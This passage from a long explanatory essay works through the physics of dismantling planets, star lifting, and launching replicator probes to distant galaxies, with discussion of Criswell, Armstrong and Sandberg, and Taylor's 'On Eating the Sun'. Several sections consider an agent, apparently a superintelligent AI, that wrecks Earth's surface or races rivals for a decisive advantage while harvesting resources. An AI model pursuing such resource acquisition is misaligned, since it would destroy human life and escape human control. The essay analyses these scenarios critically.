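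The table's figures are for bare rock, but Earth's oceans would turn to steam and trap heat until the surface was hotter than 1,000 K, and Venus already has a thick carbon dioxide atmosphere. The builders would have to remove the oceans and the atmosphere first, because until then heat would escape far more slowly than the table's figures imply. The oceans make up only about 1/4,000 of Earth's mass, and the atmosphere about 1/10,000 of Venus's.

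### What could beat the heat limit

Better launchers would help most directly. In *Planetary Dismantlement* (1999), Bradbury answers a sceptic who doubted that Mercury could be taken apart in 11 days. He agrees that the problem is converting incoming power without wasting it as heat, and suggests beaming the power down with single-colour lasers. But dismantling Earth in a century at 1,000 K would require the whole chain from receiver to launcher to be about 99.98 per cent efficient. No published design comes near this, and microwave receivers alone lose around a tenth of the power.

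The rock could carry some heat away. Lifting an average kilogram off Earth takes 38 megajoules, and warming it by 1,000 K takes 0.5 to 1 megajoule. A launcher that wasted no more than about one per cent of its energy could therefore, in principle, put all its waste heat into the cargo and let the cargo cool in space. This works only while the rock starts out cool. Below about 100 kilometres, Earth's rock is already hotter than 1,000 K, and the machinery would have to handle that heat as well.

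Radiators could also be placed away from the surface. With 90 per cent efficiency and radiators at 1,000 K, taking Earth apart in 31 years would require a radiating area about 880 times Earth's surface area, even before correcting for shrinkage. A shell with that area would have a radius of about 190,000 km, half the distance to the Moon. As on Mercury, the radiators would need little material, and the hard part would be getting the heat to them. If the coolant warmed by 500 K on each trip, the pipes would have to circulate about eight kilograms of it for every kilogram of rock the launchers removed.

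Orion's Arm's *Planetary Resource Extraction and Disassembly*, an article from a shared science-fiction setting, describes shells of this kind with orbital rings reaching down to the planet. It includes no calculations of how the pipes would work or what would hold them up. It illustrates the idea but is not evidence that anyone could build such a shell.

Spinning the planet apart avoids most of the heat because it turns electrical power into motion without smelting or launching anything from the ground. If the cables formed a layer of aluminium a metre thick, the current for the 20-year schedule would release roughly 1.2 kilowatts of heat per square metre, which the surface could radiate at about 380 K. This figure excludes friction between the outer layers and the liquid core, which would speed up at different rates.

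Of these methods, only Dyson's spinning scheme has something like a worked design, which specifies the conductors, the source of torque and the breakup point. It is still incomplete, because the generators need a steady supply of momentum and the builders have to clear away the disc. Near-lossless launchers and remote radiators are still only requirements, and nobody has designed a machine that meets them.

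A large enough explosion could break up the whole planet at once. Freitas suggests using an antimatter asteroid perhaps 6 km wide. Supplying Earth's binding energy would take about 1.2 trillion tonnes of antimatter, and making that much would use at least a week of the Sun's output. The agent would then have to collect the debris, as it would after boiling Mercury.

### Ruining the surface takes far less

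These long timescales would not protect life on Earth. *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* (2015) distinguishes destroying parts of an inhabited planet from unbinding the planet itself, which takes far more energy. Boiling all the oceans away takes about 3.6 × 10²⁷ joules, which is less than ten seconds of the Sun's total output and about a sixty-thousandth of Earth's binding energy. A mining operation that held the ground at 1,000 K would give off enough waste heat to boil the oceans away in about four years, and it would kill nearly everything on the surface much sooner.

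Removing the top ten kilometres of Earth, including every city, forest and farm, would take about a century at 1,000 K and 90 per cent efficiency, and would give the agent about a quarter of one per cent of the planet's mass. An agent that wanted only the surface, or did not care what happened to it, would not have to wait for the rest. It could also wreck the surface without mining, by running too much industry there or by letting its swarm block the sunlight.

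Mining gently enough to leave the surface habitable would be extremely slow. If the agent kept its waste heat below 10¹⁵ watts, the ceiling Freitas proposed in 1999 for all machinery on Earth, and its launchers were 90 per cent efficient, it would need about 800 million years to remove the planet. The surface would stop being habitable long before the end. To take most of Earth's matter within even a million years, the agent would have to make the planet uninhabitable.

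## Drawing matter out of the Sun

An agent that took apart every planet would hold only about 0.13 per cent of the solar system's mass. Almost all the rest is in the Sun, and the agent could reach it only by star lifting.

The Sun is roughly 70 per cent hydrogen, which is mainly valuable as fuel. The Sun fuses about 600 million tonnes of it a second and radiates the energy whether or not anyone can use it. When its core runs out of hydrogen, about five billion years from now, it will have fused only around a tenth of its mass. An agent that extracted the hydrogen and stored it could fuse it when needed, and could eventually fuse all of it.

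The Sun also contains building material. Elements heavier than helium make up a little over 1 per cent of its mass, or some 4,500 Earth masses, including more than 400 Earth masses of iron. But getting a kilogram of these elements means lifting about 75 kilograms of solar material, which takes nearly 400,000 times as much energy as lifting an average kilogram off Earth. An agent short of rock would therefore probably turn to the planets first.

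A third use is to make the star last longer, because lighter stars burn their fuel much more slowly.

### Criswell's plan

The space scientist David Criswell proposed star lifting at a conference on interstellar migration at Los Alamos in 1983, and published the idea in 1985. Badescu and Cathcart (2006) summarise his plan in *Stellar Engines and the Controlled Movement of the Sun*. It would remove 6.5 × 10¹⁸ tonnes of plasma (hot, electrically charged gas) from the Sun each year for about 300 million years, starting between AD 2170 and 5650. The plasma would leave from the Sun's poles, cool, and be stored nearby. Criswell wanted to divide the Sun into smaller units that would last far longer and give light that people could use more efficiently. The rest of the Sun would become a white dwarf, a small, dense remnant, without first swelling into a red giant.

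The lifting would take about a tenth of the Sun's present light, so there is enough energy for the planned rate. The end state is harder to explain, because the plan would remove about 98 per cent of the Sun over 300 million years, while the white dwarf that the Sun will leave naturally should have about half its present mass.

### Heating, steering and squeezing

The Sun already loses about 3 × 10¹⁶ kg of matter a year through the solar wind, according to *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (Harry, 2026). Most star-lifting schemes are designed to strengthen this flow and then catch it.

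The first step is to heat the gas. Matthew Caplan, a physicist who designed an engine for moving the Sun, suggested using mirrors to reflect sunlight back onto a small region of its surface. Centauri Dreams' *Moving a Civilization* (2026) quotes him comparing the result to Wolf–Rayet stars, which are so hot and bright that their light drives off strong winds. But the limit on focusing sunlight at Mercury also applies here, so plain mirrors could at most double the energy reaching a small spot. That would raise the spot's temperature from 5,772 K to about 6,900 K, whereas gas needs to reach several million kelvin to escape by its own heat.

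The mirrors would therefore have to rely on light pressure. If every photon pushed on the gas once, the Sun's entire output could drive off about 6.5 × 10¹⁹ kg a year at escape speed. That is 2,000 times what the solar wind carries away, but only a thousandth of what the same energy could lift if all of it went into moving the gas.

Lasers, microwaves and particle beams do not have this limit. The best target is probably the Sun's thin outer atmosphere, which is already hotter than a million kelvin and radiates little of its heat away. Freitas describes an older proposal by the Soviet astrophysicist Iosif Shklovskii for a gamma-ray laser of at least 10¹⁵ watts that would strip matter from a star until the star went out. At that power, the laser could lift no more than five tonnes a second, and removing the whole Sun would take 10¹⁹ years. Freitas also suggests that the laser might set off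 a supernova by delivering 10⁷ watts per square metre, but the Sun's surface already emits six times that much power per square metre.

The second step is to steer the wind. A ring of particle accelerators would circle the Sun's equator, each exchanging beams of positive and negative ions with its neighbours. The beams would form a huge electric current, whose magnetic field would direct the wind into two jets along the Sun's axis. Magnetic nozzles at the poles would convert some of the gas's heat into outward speed.

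The magnetic field would not need to be very strong. A flow of one lunar mass a year at escape speed, spread over the Sun's whole surface, would press on the field at about 200 pascals. A field of 0.02 tesla could withstand that pressure, and sunspots have fields ten times as strong. But the field would have to fill a region the size of the Sun, which would take a ring current of roughly 25 trillion amperes.

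Criswell also proposed a way to combine heating and steering, which he called "huff-n-puff". The stations in the ring would not orbit, and only the push of the ring's magnetic field would hold them up. The operators would switch off the current, let the stations fall toward the Sun, and then switch the current back on. The field would stop the fall, squeeze the Sun's atmosphere and drive gas out through the poles. The stations would rise, and the cycle would repeat. Several rings working in turn would smooth out the flow. Another variant puts the ring over the poles and turns it faster than the Sun rotates, so that the field flings gas outward at the equator.

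The third step is to collect the gas. In Caplan's engine, electric or magnetic fields funnel the solar wind into a machine that separates hydrogen from helium, fuses the helium to drive a jet, and returns the hydrogen to the Sun. A commenter under *On Eating the Sun* proposed instead cooling and keeping most of the gas, and firing some back at high speed to balance the momentum. Uneven jets would push the Sun. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) credits Martyn Fogg with turning this effect into a method of propulsion in 1989, building on Criswell's scheme.

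None of these proposals is a working design. A plain black plate two solar radii from the Sun's centre would heat to about 3,400 K, so a ring close enough to squeeze the Sun would need excellent mirrors and cooling. Harry places the mirrors at ten solar radii, where such a plate would still reach about 1,500 K.

### A lunar mass a year

The minimum energy needed to lift a kilogram off the Sun follows from the escape speed of 617.6 km/s:

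½v² = GM/R = 1.9 × 10¹¹ joules.

Published values vary because of errors. Harry's table lists a value ten times too low, and an estimate by Gregory Matloff, which later work repeats, is a hundred times too high.

If all the Sun's light went into lifting, the rate would be

L / (GM/R) = 6.3 × 10²² kg a year,

where L is the solar luminosity. This is 86 per cent of the Moon's mass. At that rate, lifting one Earth mass of solar gas would take 94 years, and lifting enough to extract one Earth mass of heavy elements would take about 7,000. The whole Sun would take

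GM² / RL = 31 million years.

This falls between the 19 and 47 million years from the two binding-energy models. Another commenter on *On Eating the Sun* noted that about half the energy needed to pull the Sun apart is already inside it as heat. Using that heat could cut the 47 million years to about 24 million, but only if the gas expanded slowly enough to do useful work.

A larger correction goes the other way. A star's brightness falls roughly as the fourth power of its mass, so a shrinking Sun would supply less and less power for lifting. Ordinary stars of different masses have similar ratios of mass to radius, which means the cost per kilogram stays about the same. The time needed to reduce the Sun from its present mass M₀ to M is then

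t = (31 million years / 3) × [(M₀/M)³ − 1].

Removing half the Sun would take 73 million years, and reducing it to a tenth would take billions. The formula assumes that the Sun always settles to the normal brightness for its remaining mass. Settling would take tens of millions of years, so the time needed to remove the first half might be somewhat different. Still, an agent relying on sunlight alone would remove matter more slowly as the Sun lost mass.

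### Burning some of the hydrogen to lift the rest

Fusing a kilogram of hydrogen into helium releases about 6.3 × 10¹⁴ joules, enough to lift 3,300 kilograms off the Sun. Lifting the whole Sun would therefore use about 0.03 per cent of its mass, or 100 Earth masses of hydrogen. With fusion, the agent would no longer depend on the Sun's brightness, and reactors burning one load of fuel could lift many more.

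Waste heat then limits how fast the agent can lift gas. Suppose half the fusion energy lifts gas and the other half becomes heat, which leaves through radiators at 1,000 K. The radiators can be far from the Sun, so the agent has much more room for them than it would on a planet. The table shows how long lifting the whole Sun would take under this limit if the radiators form a complete sphere and weigh one kilogram per square metre.

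| Radiators at the distance of | Waste heat they can shed (Sun's output = 1) | Time to lift the whole Sun | Mass of radiators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 6 | 5 million years | 0.13 Mercury masses |
| Earth | 42 | 750,000 years | 0.85 Mercury masses |
| Jupiter | 1,100 | 28,000 years | 1.3 Earth masses |
| Neptune | 38,000 | 830 years | 43 Earth masses |

Most of this heat comes from the reactors and lifting machinery. The gas adds little, because cooling and neutralising a kilogram of plasma releases less than 1 per cent of the energy used to lift it.

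The reactors might be a tighter limit than the radiators. ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, has a 23,000-tonne core designed to produce 500 megawatts, or about 22 watts per kilogram. If an agent turned all the rock and metal in the inner solar system into reactors this heavy for their output, they would produce less power than the Sun does. ITER is also meant to burn rare forms of hydrogen that fuse more readily than ordinary hydrogen, which fuses so slowly that the Sun's core produces less heat per kilogram than a human body. Harry proposes a faster route that fuses helium to carbon and then adds hydrogen. It yields about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ joules per kilogram of fuel, still nearly 700 times the energy needed to lift a kilogram out of the Sun, but needs temperatures around 100 million kelvin.

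Suppose instead that reactors could produce 100 kilowatts per kilogram. Each kilogram of reactors and radiators could then lift 4.4 kilograms of solar gas a year, containing about 60 grams of heavy elements for building more equipment. If the agent used all of those elements, its equipment would double every 12 years. Starting from a lifting power equal to the Sun's output, the agent could reach 1,600 times that power in about 125 years. With reactors like ITER, the doubling time would be 28,000 years. The time needed to dismantle the Sun therefore depends largely on the power per kilogram of reactors that nobody has designed, and that figure is uncertain by a factor of thousands.

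### Making the Sun last longer

Removing a little of the Sun takes far less power. In *Lazarus Stars*, Scoggins and Kipping (2022) calculated how much mass a civilisation would have to remove to keep its planet's sunlight steady as its star aged. The Sun is slowly brightening and will make Earth uninhabitable long before it runs out of fuel.

How bright the Sun can be without changing the sunlight Earth receives depends on where the gas goes. If the gas stays inside Earth's orbit, the orbit doesn't change, so the Sun's luminosity L has to stay constant. If the gas leaves the solar system, the Sun's pull weakens and Earth drifts outward. Earth's angular momentum stays the same, so its distance r is proportional to 1/M, where M is the Sun's mass. The sunlight Earth receives is proportional to L/r², so LM² has to stay constant. The Sun can then brighten a little as it loses mass, and the civilisation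 can remove mass more slowly.

Scoggins and Kipping found a required rate of about 2 × 10¹⁹ kg a year, or 2 per cent of the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid. The Sun would then spend 16 billion years on the main sequence (the period when a star fuses hydrogen in its core) if the gas left the system and 20 billion if it stayed, compared with about 10 billion naturally. They estimate that lifting the gas would take 0.03 per cent of the Sun's output if it stayed and 3 per cent if it left. The 3 per cent figure relies on Matloff's inflated energy per kilogram, and the correct figure is also about 0.03 per cent.

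The longer lifetimes are doubtful. Scoggins and Kipping calculated them by moving between models of natural stars with different masses, as if a Sun reduced to 0.8 solar masses would become like a star born at that mass. But the Sun has already used up much of the hydrogen in its core, and fresh gas from the outer layers does not mix into the core. They acknowledge that this makes their results approximate.

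Harry instead simulated removing 5 × 10¹⁹ kg a year from the Sun itself. This delayed the end of the main sequence only from 4.7 to 5.1 billion years from now, even though the rate was two and a half times as high. But Earth stayed in the habitable zone for another 9.2 billion years rather than 1.7 billion. The simulation is better evidence for how long the Sun would last because it follows the Sun's actual core.

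Removing much more matter might get around the problem. Small stars mix all the way through, which brings fresh hydrogen to the core. Scoggins and Kipping suggest reducing the Sun to a red dwarf, a small dim star, with a tenth of its present mass. It could then shine for about five trillion years. Feeding it the stored hydrogen and removing the helium it made might extend this to 50 trillion. The plan starts at ten times the basic lifting rate. At that rate, removing nine-tenths of the Sun would take about nine billion years. Scoggins and Kipping think the lifting could take a third of the Sun's output, again because of Matloff's figure, but it would take about 0.3 per cent, so an agent could go much faster.

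### Taylor's case for eating the Sun

In January 2025, Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *On Eating the Sun* that someone or something will probably turn at least half of the Sun's mass-energy into computers, supporting machines and fuel within 10,000 years.

Taylor argues that technological progress has accelerated because useful inventions rarely disappear and each makes others easier. At some stage, she argues, technology will advance very quickly, and more computing will speed it up further. She cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's limit on computation, under which a machine with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Nearly all of a machine's energy is in its mass, and reversible computers could in principle run without using much of it up. An agent therefore needs mass above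 all, and nearly all the mass nearby is in the Sun. AI that far surpassed humans could work out how to extract it.

Taylor expects this to happen whether one agent is in charge or many compete. Competitors would need machines to avoid falling behind. A single agent might be more careful about irreversible decisions, but it could later turn its machines into something else. One reader went further, arguing that taking the Sun apart is reversible while letting it burn is not. This is mostly right about fuel, because lifting a kilogram of solar gas takes less than a thousandth of the energy its hydrogen could release.

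The weakest part of the argument is the timing. One reader expected the logistics alone to take longer than 10,000 years. Taylor replied that a superintelligence would have enough new technology to manage it, and another reader objected that she had barely argued for this claim, on which the whole post depends. Lifting half the Sun in that time means removing 17 Earth masses a year, using 1,600 times the Sun's power output. If the machinery wasted as much energy as it used for lifting, its radiators at 1,000 K would form a sphere larger than Jupiter's orbit. Earth, inside that sphere, would heat to about 1,000 K unless something shielded it. The very light reactors described above could make the power available within a few centuries, but the project would be impossible with anything like present reactors. Taylor's date is therefore a guess about engineering that known physics neither supports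 nor rules out.

Her reason for hurrying is questionable too. Lloyd's limit applies to any physical system, but reaching it would mean converting a computer's mass entirely into energy, at temperatures of hundreds of millions of degrees. A computer made of ordinary atoms runs out of power or overheats long before its mass-energy becomes the limit. Hydrogen and helium are also poor materials for computers. Until those limits change, an agent would get more computing from a swarm around the Sun than from a store of solar gas.

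The Sun also uses its fuel slowly. It fuses 1.9 × 10¹⁹ kg of hydrogen a year, about a hundred-billionth of its mass. Waiting 10,000 years would use up a ten-millionth of the Sun, and waiting ten million years a ten-thousandth. A Dyson swarm could collect the light and use some of that energy, for which the agent would lose only the choice of when to use it.

An agent could also take only part of the Sun. One of Taylor's critics suggested removing 0.1 per cent, which would have no effect on Earth. This would take about 31,000 years using the Sun's entire output, or less with fusion, and would yield more than twice as much heavy material as all the rocky bodies of the inner solar system. Another reader proposed removing two-thirds, which would turn the Sun into a red dwarf that could last trillions of years, and using mirrors to make up for the light Earth lost.

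An agent that expected a rival to take the hydrogen, or to turn it into a larger fleet of machines, might have to start lifting early, before it had any use for the gas. Without a rival, it has almost no reason to rush for fuel, and any urgency has to come from what it wants to do beyond the solar system.

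## Launching probes to every reachable galaxy

The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so an agent that wants their matter has a reason to hurry. It could start launching probes long before it had used up the planets. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a finished Dyson swarm would need at most about six hours to power launches to every reachable galaxy, if each probe delivers a 30-gram replicator. With a 500-tonne replicator, the launches would take between 754 and 11,400 years.

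Older schemes for settling the galaxy send probes from star to star, but this one sends them straight to each galaxy. A coasting probe burns no fuel, so reaching a distant galaxy takes little more fuel than reaching a near one. On arrival, the replicator would land on an asteroid or planet, build a swarm around the local star and launch a second wave of probes to the other stars in that galaxy. Probes travelling at 99 per cent of light speed could reach about 4.1 billion galaxies. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) gives a similar estimate of one to ten billion, and estimates that a civilisation would launch between a billion and a trillion probes to reach them.

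### Stopping a 30-gram machine

The 30-gram estimate is based on acorns, the smallest of which weigh about a gram. Armstrong and Sandberg allow 30 times as much for a machine that has to crawl over an asteroid and extract its own materials. Its instructions would add almost no mass, since a gram of DNA can hold about 9 × 10²⁰ bits. But an acorn grows in wet soil under a breathable atmosphere, while the lightest version of NASA's lunar factory, which starts from bare rock, weighs 63 tonnes. Armstrong and Sandberg's upper limit of 500 tonnes comes from Freitas's 1980 probe.

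A launcher that stays behind, such as a long row of electromagnetic coils, gives the probe its speed. The probe has to carry whatever it needs to stop. For a rocket, the relativistic rocket equation gives

m₀/m₁ = e^((c/u) artanh(v/c)),

where m₀ is the mass at launch, m₁ the mass after stopping, v the speed to lose, u the speed of the exhaust and c the speed of light. The exhaust leaves at about 4 per cent of light speed from a fission rocket, 8 per cent from a fusion rocket and 57 per cent from an antimatter rocket. To stop from half the speed of light, a fission probe must weigh a million times as much as its replicator. A fusion probe stopping from 80 per cent needs a ratio of about 450,000, and an antimatter probe stopping from 99 per cent needs only 107.

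Exhaust speed is in the exponent of the rocket equation, so small errors in it have large effects on the fuel required. *Specific Impulse and the Fuel Component of the Probe's Mass* credits Oliver Habryka with spotting the problem and calculates that halving a fission rocket's exhaust speed multiplies the fuel a millionfold. Habryka found one design that might reach an exhaust speed of 3 to 5 per cent of light speed with existing materials, the fission-fragment rocket, though nobody has built one. At 3 per cent, the launch mass would be about 90 times the published figure.

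Fission fuel also decays on the way. Uranium-235 has a half-life of 704 million years, so half of it would be gone before a probe traveling at half the speed of light had covered 400 million light-years, a tenth of its maximum range. Fusion fuel lasts longer. Its tritium would soon decay into helium-3, but helium-3 also fuses with deuterium and releases about as much energy.

A probe might stop without a rocket by using a magnetic sail, a superconducting loop whose field drags on the thin gas of the target galaxy. The sail could slow a probe from 99 per cent of light speed in about two centuries, according to a result Sandberg described to Muehlhauser (2014) in *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization*. The 2013 plan omits such sails to stay cautious, but it includes an option with no brakes, in which the expansion of the universe slows the probe relative to the galaxies around it. This works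 only for the farthest targets. A probe launched at 99 per cent of light speed would still be moving at half light speed after 40 billion years, and more than nine-tenths of the galaxies in range are closer than the point it would have reached by then.

### Spare copies for the dust

At these speeds one grain of dust can destroy a probe. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe survives impacts of up to 800 kilojoules, about the energy of a grenade blast. At 99 per cent of light speed, a grain a hundredth of a millimetre across carries that much. The number of probes to launch so that one arrives on average is

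R = e^(dAρ),

where d is the distance, A the area of the probe's front end and ρ the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. With a front of one square centimetre, R is about 31 for the farthest galaxies. The plan sends 40 fast probes to every galaxy, which gives the farthest ones a 73 per cent chance of receiving at least one and nearer ones better odds. It sends only two of the slower fission or fusion probes to each.

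The density of large dust grains between galaxies is uncertain. The plan uses a value from X-ray observations that *Combined constraints on intergalactic dust* (2012) treats as an upper limit for grains a thousandth of a millimetre in size, and the limits on larger grains are the weakest. Armstrong and Sandberg warn that ten times as much large dust would make it hard to leave the Local Group, the cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. But by their formula, an unshielded probe in that much dust would still travel about 390 million light-years on average before a fatal hit. That is far beyond the Local Group, though the most distant galaxies would be out of reach.

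The narrow front is harder to achieve with the heavy probes. A 5-kilogram probe could fit behind a front of one square centimetre, but a 15-tonne probe that narrow would be 150 km long at the density of water. It would more likely need a shield, such as a lightweight sheet flying ahead to ionise incoming particles so that a magnetic field could push them aside.

Dust in parts of our own galaxy is up to a few million times denser, and an unshielded probe could travel only about 3,000 light-years through it. The agent might therefore have to send a few probes to staging points about ten thousand light-years outside the Milky Way and launch the main fleet from there. In that case, it would launch very little from the solar system.

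### Six hours or eleven thousand years

The table gives the main figures from Armstrong and Sandberg's energy calculation. They keep the swarm's efficiency of one third and assume the launchers waste half of its power.

| | Fission | Fusion | Antimatter | No rocket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch mass with a 30-gram replicator | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 5 kg | 1 kg |
| Launch speed (light = 100%) | 50% | 80% | 99% | 99% |
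| Galaxies in range | 116 million | 762 million | 4.13 billion | 4.13 billion |
| Probes launched | 231 million | 1.52 billion | 165 billion | 165 billion |
| Total energy (J) | 1.13 × 10²⁹ | 1.37 × 10³⁰ | 5.27 × 10²⁹ | 9.05 × 10²⁸ |
| Launch time, 30-gram replicator | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours | 24 minutes |
| Launch time, 500-tonne replicator | 938 years | 11,400 years | 4,390 years | 754 years |

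The last column counts every galaxy in range, so it is realistic only for probes with some other brake, such as a magnetic sail. The antimatter column assumes that the agent can make antimatter without wasting energy, but even if it wasted 99 per cent, the launches would take only about a day and a half.

Fusion is the option that needs the most energy. Launching the probes with it takes six hours of the Sun's output, five of which go to losses. The whole fleet of probes weighs 23 billion tonnes, about as much as an asteroid 2.5 km across.

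Six hours is how long the full swarm would take to collect the energy for the launches. Launching every probe in that time would be impractical. The launchers would have to fire 70,000 fusion probes a second, each taking about as much energy as humanity now uses in three years. Even at 100,000 times the acceleration of Earth's gravity, each probe would need a track 61 million km long, slightly more than Mercury's distance from the Sun. If the agent spread the launches over a year, they would use 0.07 per cent of the swarm's output, so they could begin while the swarm was still small.

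Launch time is proportional to the replicator's mass. With fusion rockets, launching the probes would take eight days if each replicator weighed one kilogram, 23 years if it weighed one tonne, and about 2,300 years if it weighed as much as NASA's 100-tonne lunar seed. The six-hour estimate therefore depends on a self-copying machine that weighs about 30 grams. Under the plan, the probe can consume its own engine as it slows down, so the last few grams of fuel have to burn in a fusion rocket that weighs only grams, and nobody knows how to build one.

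Heavy replicators also run into fuel shortages. A fission fleet carrying 500-tonne replicators would need about 1.3 × 10²⁰ kg of uranium, while Armstrong and Sandberg put Mercury's supply at 3 × 10¹⁵ kg. At the same concentration, all the rocky bodies of the inner solar system would hold about a thousandth of the required amount, so the 938-year figure is unattainable. The equivalent fusion fleet would weigh 0.1 per cent as much as Mercury, but it would need 3,000 times as much deuterium as Earth's oceans contain, although Jupiter has enough.

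Sandberg told Muehlhauser that critics of the plan should focus on payload size and engine efficiency. He thought it would make no practical difference if launching light replicators took 15 years instead of six hours. With a fusion engine 45 per cent less efficient, however, launching 500-tonne replicators would take a billion years. If the lower efficiency means a slower exhaust, that fleet would weigh two and a half times as much as Earth.

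The agent could aim its probes at clusters of galaxies and spread out from there. Armstrong and Sandberg think this might cut the energy needed by a factor of 100 or 1,000, which would shorten the 11,400 years to between 11 and 114 years.

### More speed or more probes

The 2013 plan was meant only to show that intergalactic travel is possible. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, asks how an agent could settle as much as possible as early as possible, assuming that it can convert matter completely into energy. Suppose it has a mass R, makes a fraction f of it into probes and converts the rest. Accelerating a mass m takes (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). Setting the energy available equal to the energy required gives

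γ = 1/f, or v = c√(1 − f²).

If half the mass becomes probes, they travel at 87 per cent of light speed. If a tenth does, they travel at 99.5 per cent, but there are 80 per cent fewer of them. Hydrogen fusion releases only 0.7 per cent of the fuel's mass as energy, so an agent limited to fusion would have to burn more than 99 per cent of its mass to send the rest at 87 per cent of light speed.

The same resources can launch more light probes than heavy ones, but heavy probes survive dust better. Sandberg sets the speed limit at the point where a collision would release enough energy to break every chemical bond in the probe. In a collision with a dust grain 0.1 millimetres across, his formula limits a 30-gram probe to 13 per cent of light speed and a 5-kilogram probe to 91 per cent, while hardly constraining a 15-tonne probe.

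Interstellar gas also limits a probe's speed, because hitting it heats the probe. At 87 per cent of light speed, the hydrogen delivers 46 kilowatts per square metre to the probe's front. A one-metre cube would reach the melting point of iron at 99.7 per cent of light speed, but a thin rod could go faster because its front is small compared with the surface that radiates heat.

Probes launched at half light speed would travel 86 per cent farther if they stopped every billion years to build a new launcher and accelerate again. That would put more than six times as many galaxies in range.

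### When to wait for a faster probe

A later probe can overtake an earlier one. For a target at distance L, waiting a time d to raise the speed from v₁ to v₂ is worthwhile if

L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d.

When the target is a billion light-years away, it is worth waiting a year to make a probe faster by a billionth of light speed. An agent with only fission rockets could wait up to 750 million years for fusion rockets and still arrive sooner. Waiting makes less sense for nearby stars. In *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, Heller (2017) assumes that top speeds double every 15 years, as they have on average since 1804, and finds no gain from waiting for targets within about 22 years' travel.

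The rule also shows that an agent could make up for lost time with very little extra energy. If it launched its antimatter fleet a year late, it would need about 6 parts in 100 million more energy to reach galaxies a billion light-years away on the original date. The Sun emits that extra energy in less than a thousandth of a second. The delay would still matter, because launching on time at the higher speed would get the probes there even earlier. If the probes were already travelling at the speed limit set by dust or gas, the agent could not make up the year.

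With light replicators, the agent could send a fleet as soon as it had the power and another whenever its engines improved, so it would not really have to choose between launching and waiting.

### Racing a rival

Sandberg finds that if two groups start from the same place at the same time, the one with more resources wins, because it can send probes of the same mass to the same targets at higher speed. The weaker group could concentrate on a few galaxies, but a stronger rival that knew of this could do the same and still arrive first. Secrecy would therefore help the weaker group. The speed limits would help it too, because extra energy is useless once both fleets are travelling as fast as they safely can.

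This result assumes that the first to arrive keeps what it finds. Sandberg argues that an owner could destroy its resources before an invader took them, so invading would not be worthwhile. In 2014, however, he had told Muehlhauser that more study was needed on whether defenders have the advantage.

A group can also gain by collecting nearby resources before it launches at distant targets. In Sandberg's example, one group uses 80 per cent of a solar system's resources to reach a target 200 light-years away in 240 years. A poorer group would take 361 years if it left at once. If it first expands through nearby space and then uses everything it has gathered for one fast launch, it arrives after 214 years. To arrive before the richer group, it must gather for at least seven years but no more than 40.

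The example is optimistic for such a short distance, because Sandberg also cites an estimate that putting a new system's resources to use would alone take about 40 years. Over millions of light-years, that delay hardly matters, and the strategy is sound. The richer group could adopt it too.

Rivals racing to claim galaxies might waste much of the matter they are competing for. *[Crosspost] Relativistic Colonization* describes a scenario in which probes gather matter as they fly and throw part of it backward to go faster, until they have used up most of the reachable universe as rocket fuel. One reader objected that going from 99 to 99.9 per cent of light speed takes a great deal of energy for very little gain. That is a fair objection for a lone agent, but in a race over a billion light-years the faster probe would arrive nine million years earlier.

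Sandberg expects much less waste, because the region an agent must harvest grows only as the cube root of γ and the limits on speed eventually make more fuel pointless. His calculation covers only probes that get their speed at launch, so it does not rule out heavy waste by probes that keep refuelling. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) finds that speed also matters between species, with fast expanders tending to dominate the universe even if they arise less often than slow ones.

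### What the launches would need from Earth

With light replicators, the agent could launch its whole fleet without touching Earth. Mercury or the asteroids could supply the metal, and the Sun the energy. Earth's oceans would be a convenient source of deuterium, but icy asteroids contain it too, and the small fusion fleet needs less than 0.02 per cent of what the oceans hold.

Earth's rock would in any case come too late for the probes. Even with good launchers and the ground at 1,000 K, waste heat would limit the work so much that dismantling Earth would take about 45,000 years, four times as long as the slowest launches in the table.

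A rival in the solar system would put more pressure on Earth. If the side with more resources wins, much of the race is decided before the first launch, while both sides are still building industry. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that whoever starts the first Dyson swarm has a high chance of a decisive advantage. One reader agreed, but another could not tell whether anything specific to settling the solar system would produce such a lead.

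Exponential growth alone could produce a race between two rivals. If industry doubles every month, a month's head start means twice the resources. Both rivals would then have a strong reason to run Earth's factories as hard as they could before the work moved to Mercury, even if neither needed any of Earth's rock to build probes.

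## How much of the universe is lost by waiting

A probe leaving today could reach some galaxies that will be out of range for a probe leaving next year. If the standard model of cosmology is right, an agent with no rivals permanently loses about one part in five billion of its reachable resources for each year it delays.

### Why galaxies pass out of reach

The space between galaxies is expanding, and in 1998 astronomers found that the expansion is speeding up. The standard model, known as ΛCDM, explains this with dark energy, a property of empty space whose density never changes. Because matter thins out as space grows, dark energy increasingly controls the expansion. Eventually distances will double every 12 billion years.

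A light signal from Earth will keep passing galaxies forever, but it will pass them more and more slowly, because the gaps ahead of it keep growing. Let a(t) be the size of space at time t relative to today. In a short time dt the light crosses a distance c dt, which is only c dt/a(t) on a map that shows the galaxies at their present spacing. Its total range on that map is

R = ∫ c dt / a(t), from now to the infinite future.

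When a grows exponentially, this sum is finite. If distances already doubled every 12 billion years, R would be 12/ln 2, or 17.3 billion light-years. Space is now expanding somewhat faster than that, which reduces R to 16.5 billion light-years. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord calls everything within this radius the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 per cent of those in the observable universe.

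Light from Earth can reach some galaxies more than 14.4 billion light-years away, even though they recede faster than light, because expanding space carries the light away from Earth too. The limit is therefore farther than the 14.4 billion light-years people often assume.

Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate of 4.1 billion galaxies in range is lower than Ord's because their probes slow down as they coast and because they assume about half as many galaxies in a given volume.

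Gravity holds the 55 galaxies of the Local Group together against the expansion of the universe, so they will stay within reach. Ord calculates that everything else will be out of reach in about 150 billion years.

### Three galaxies a year

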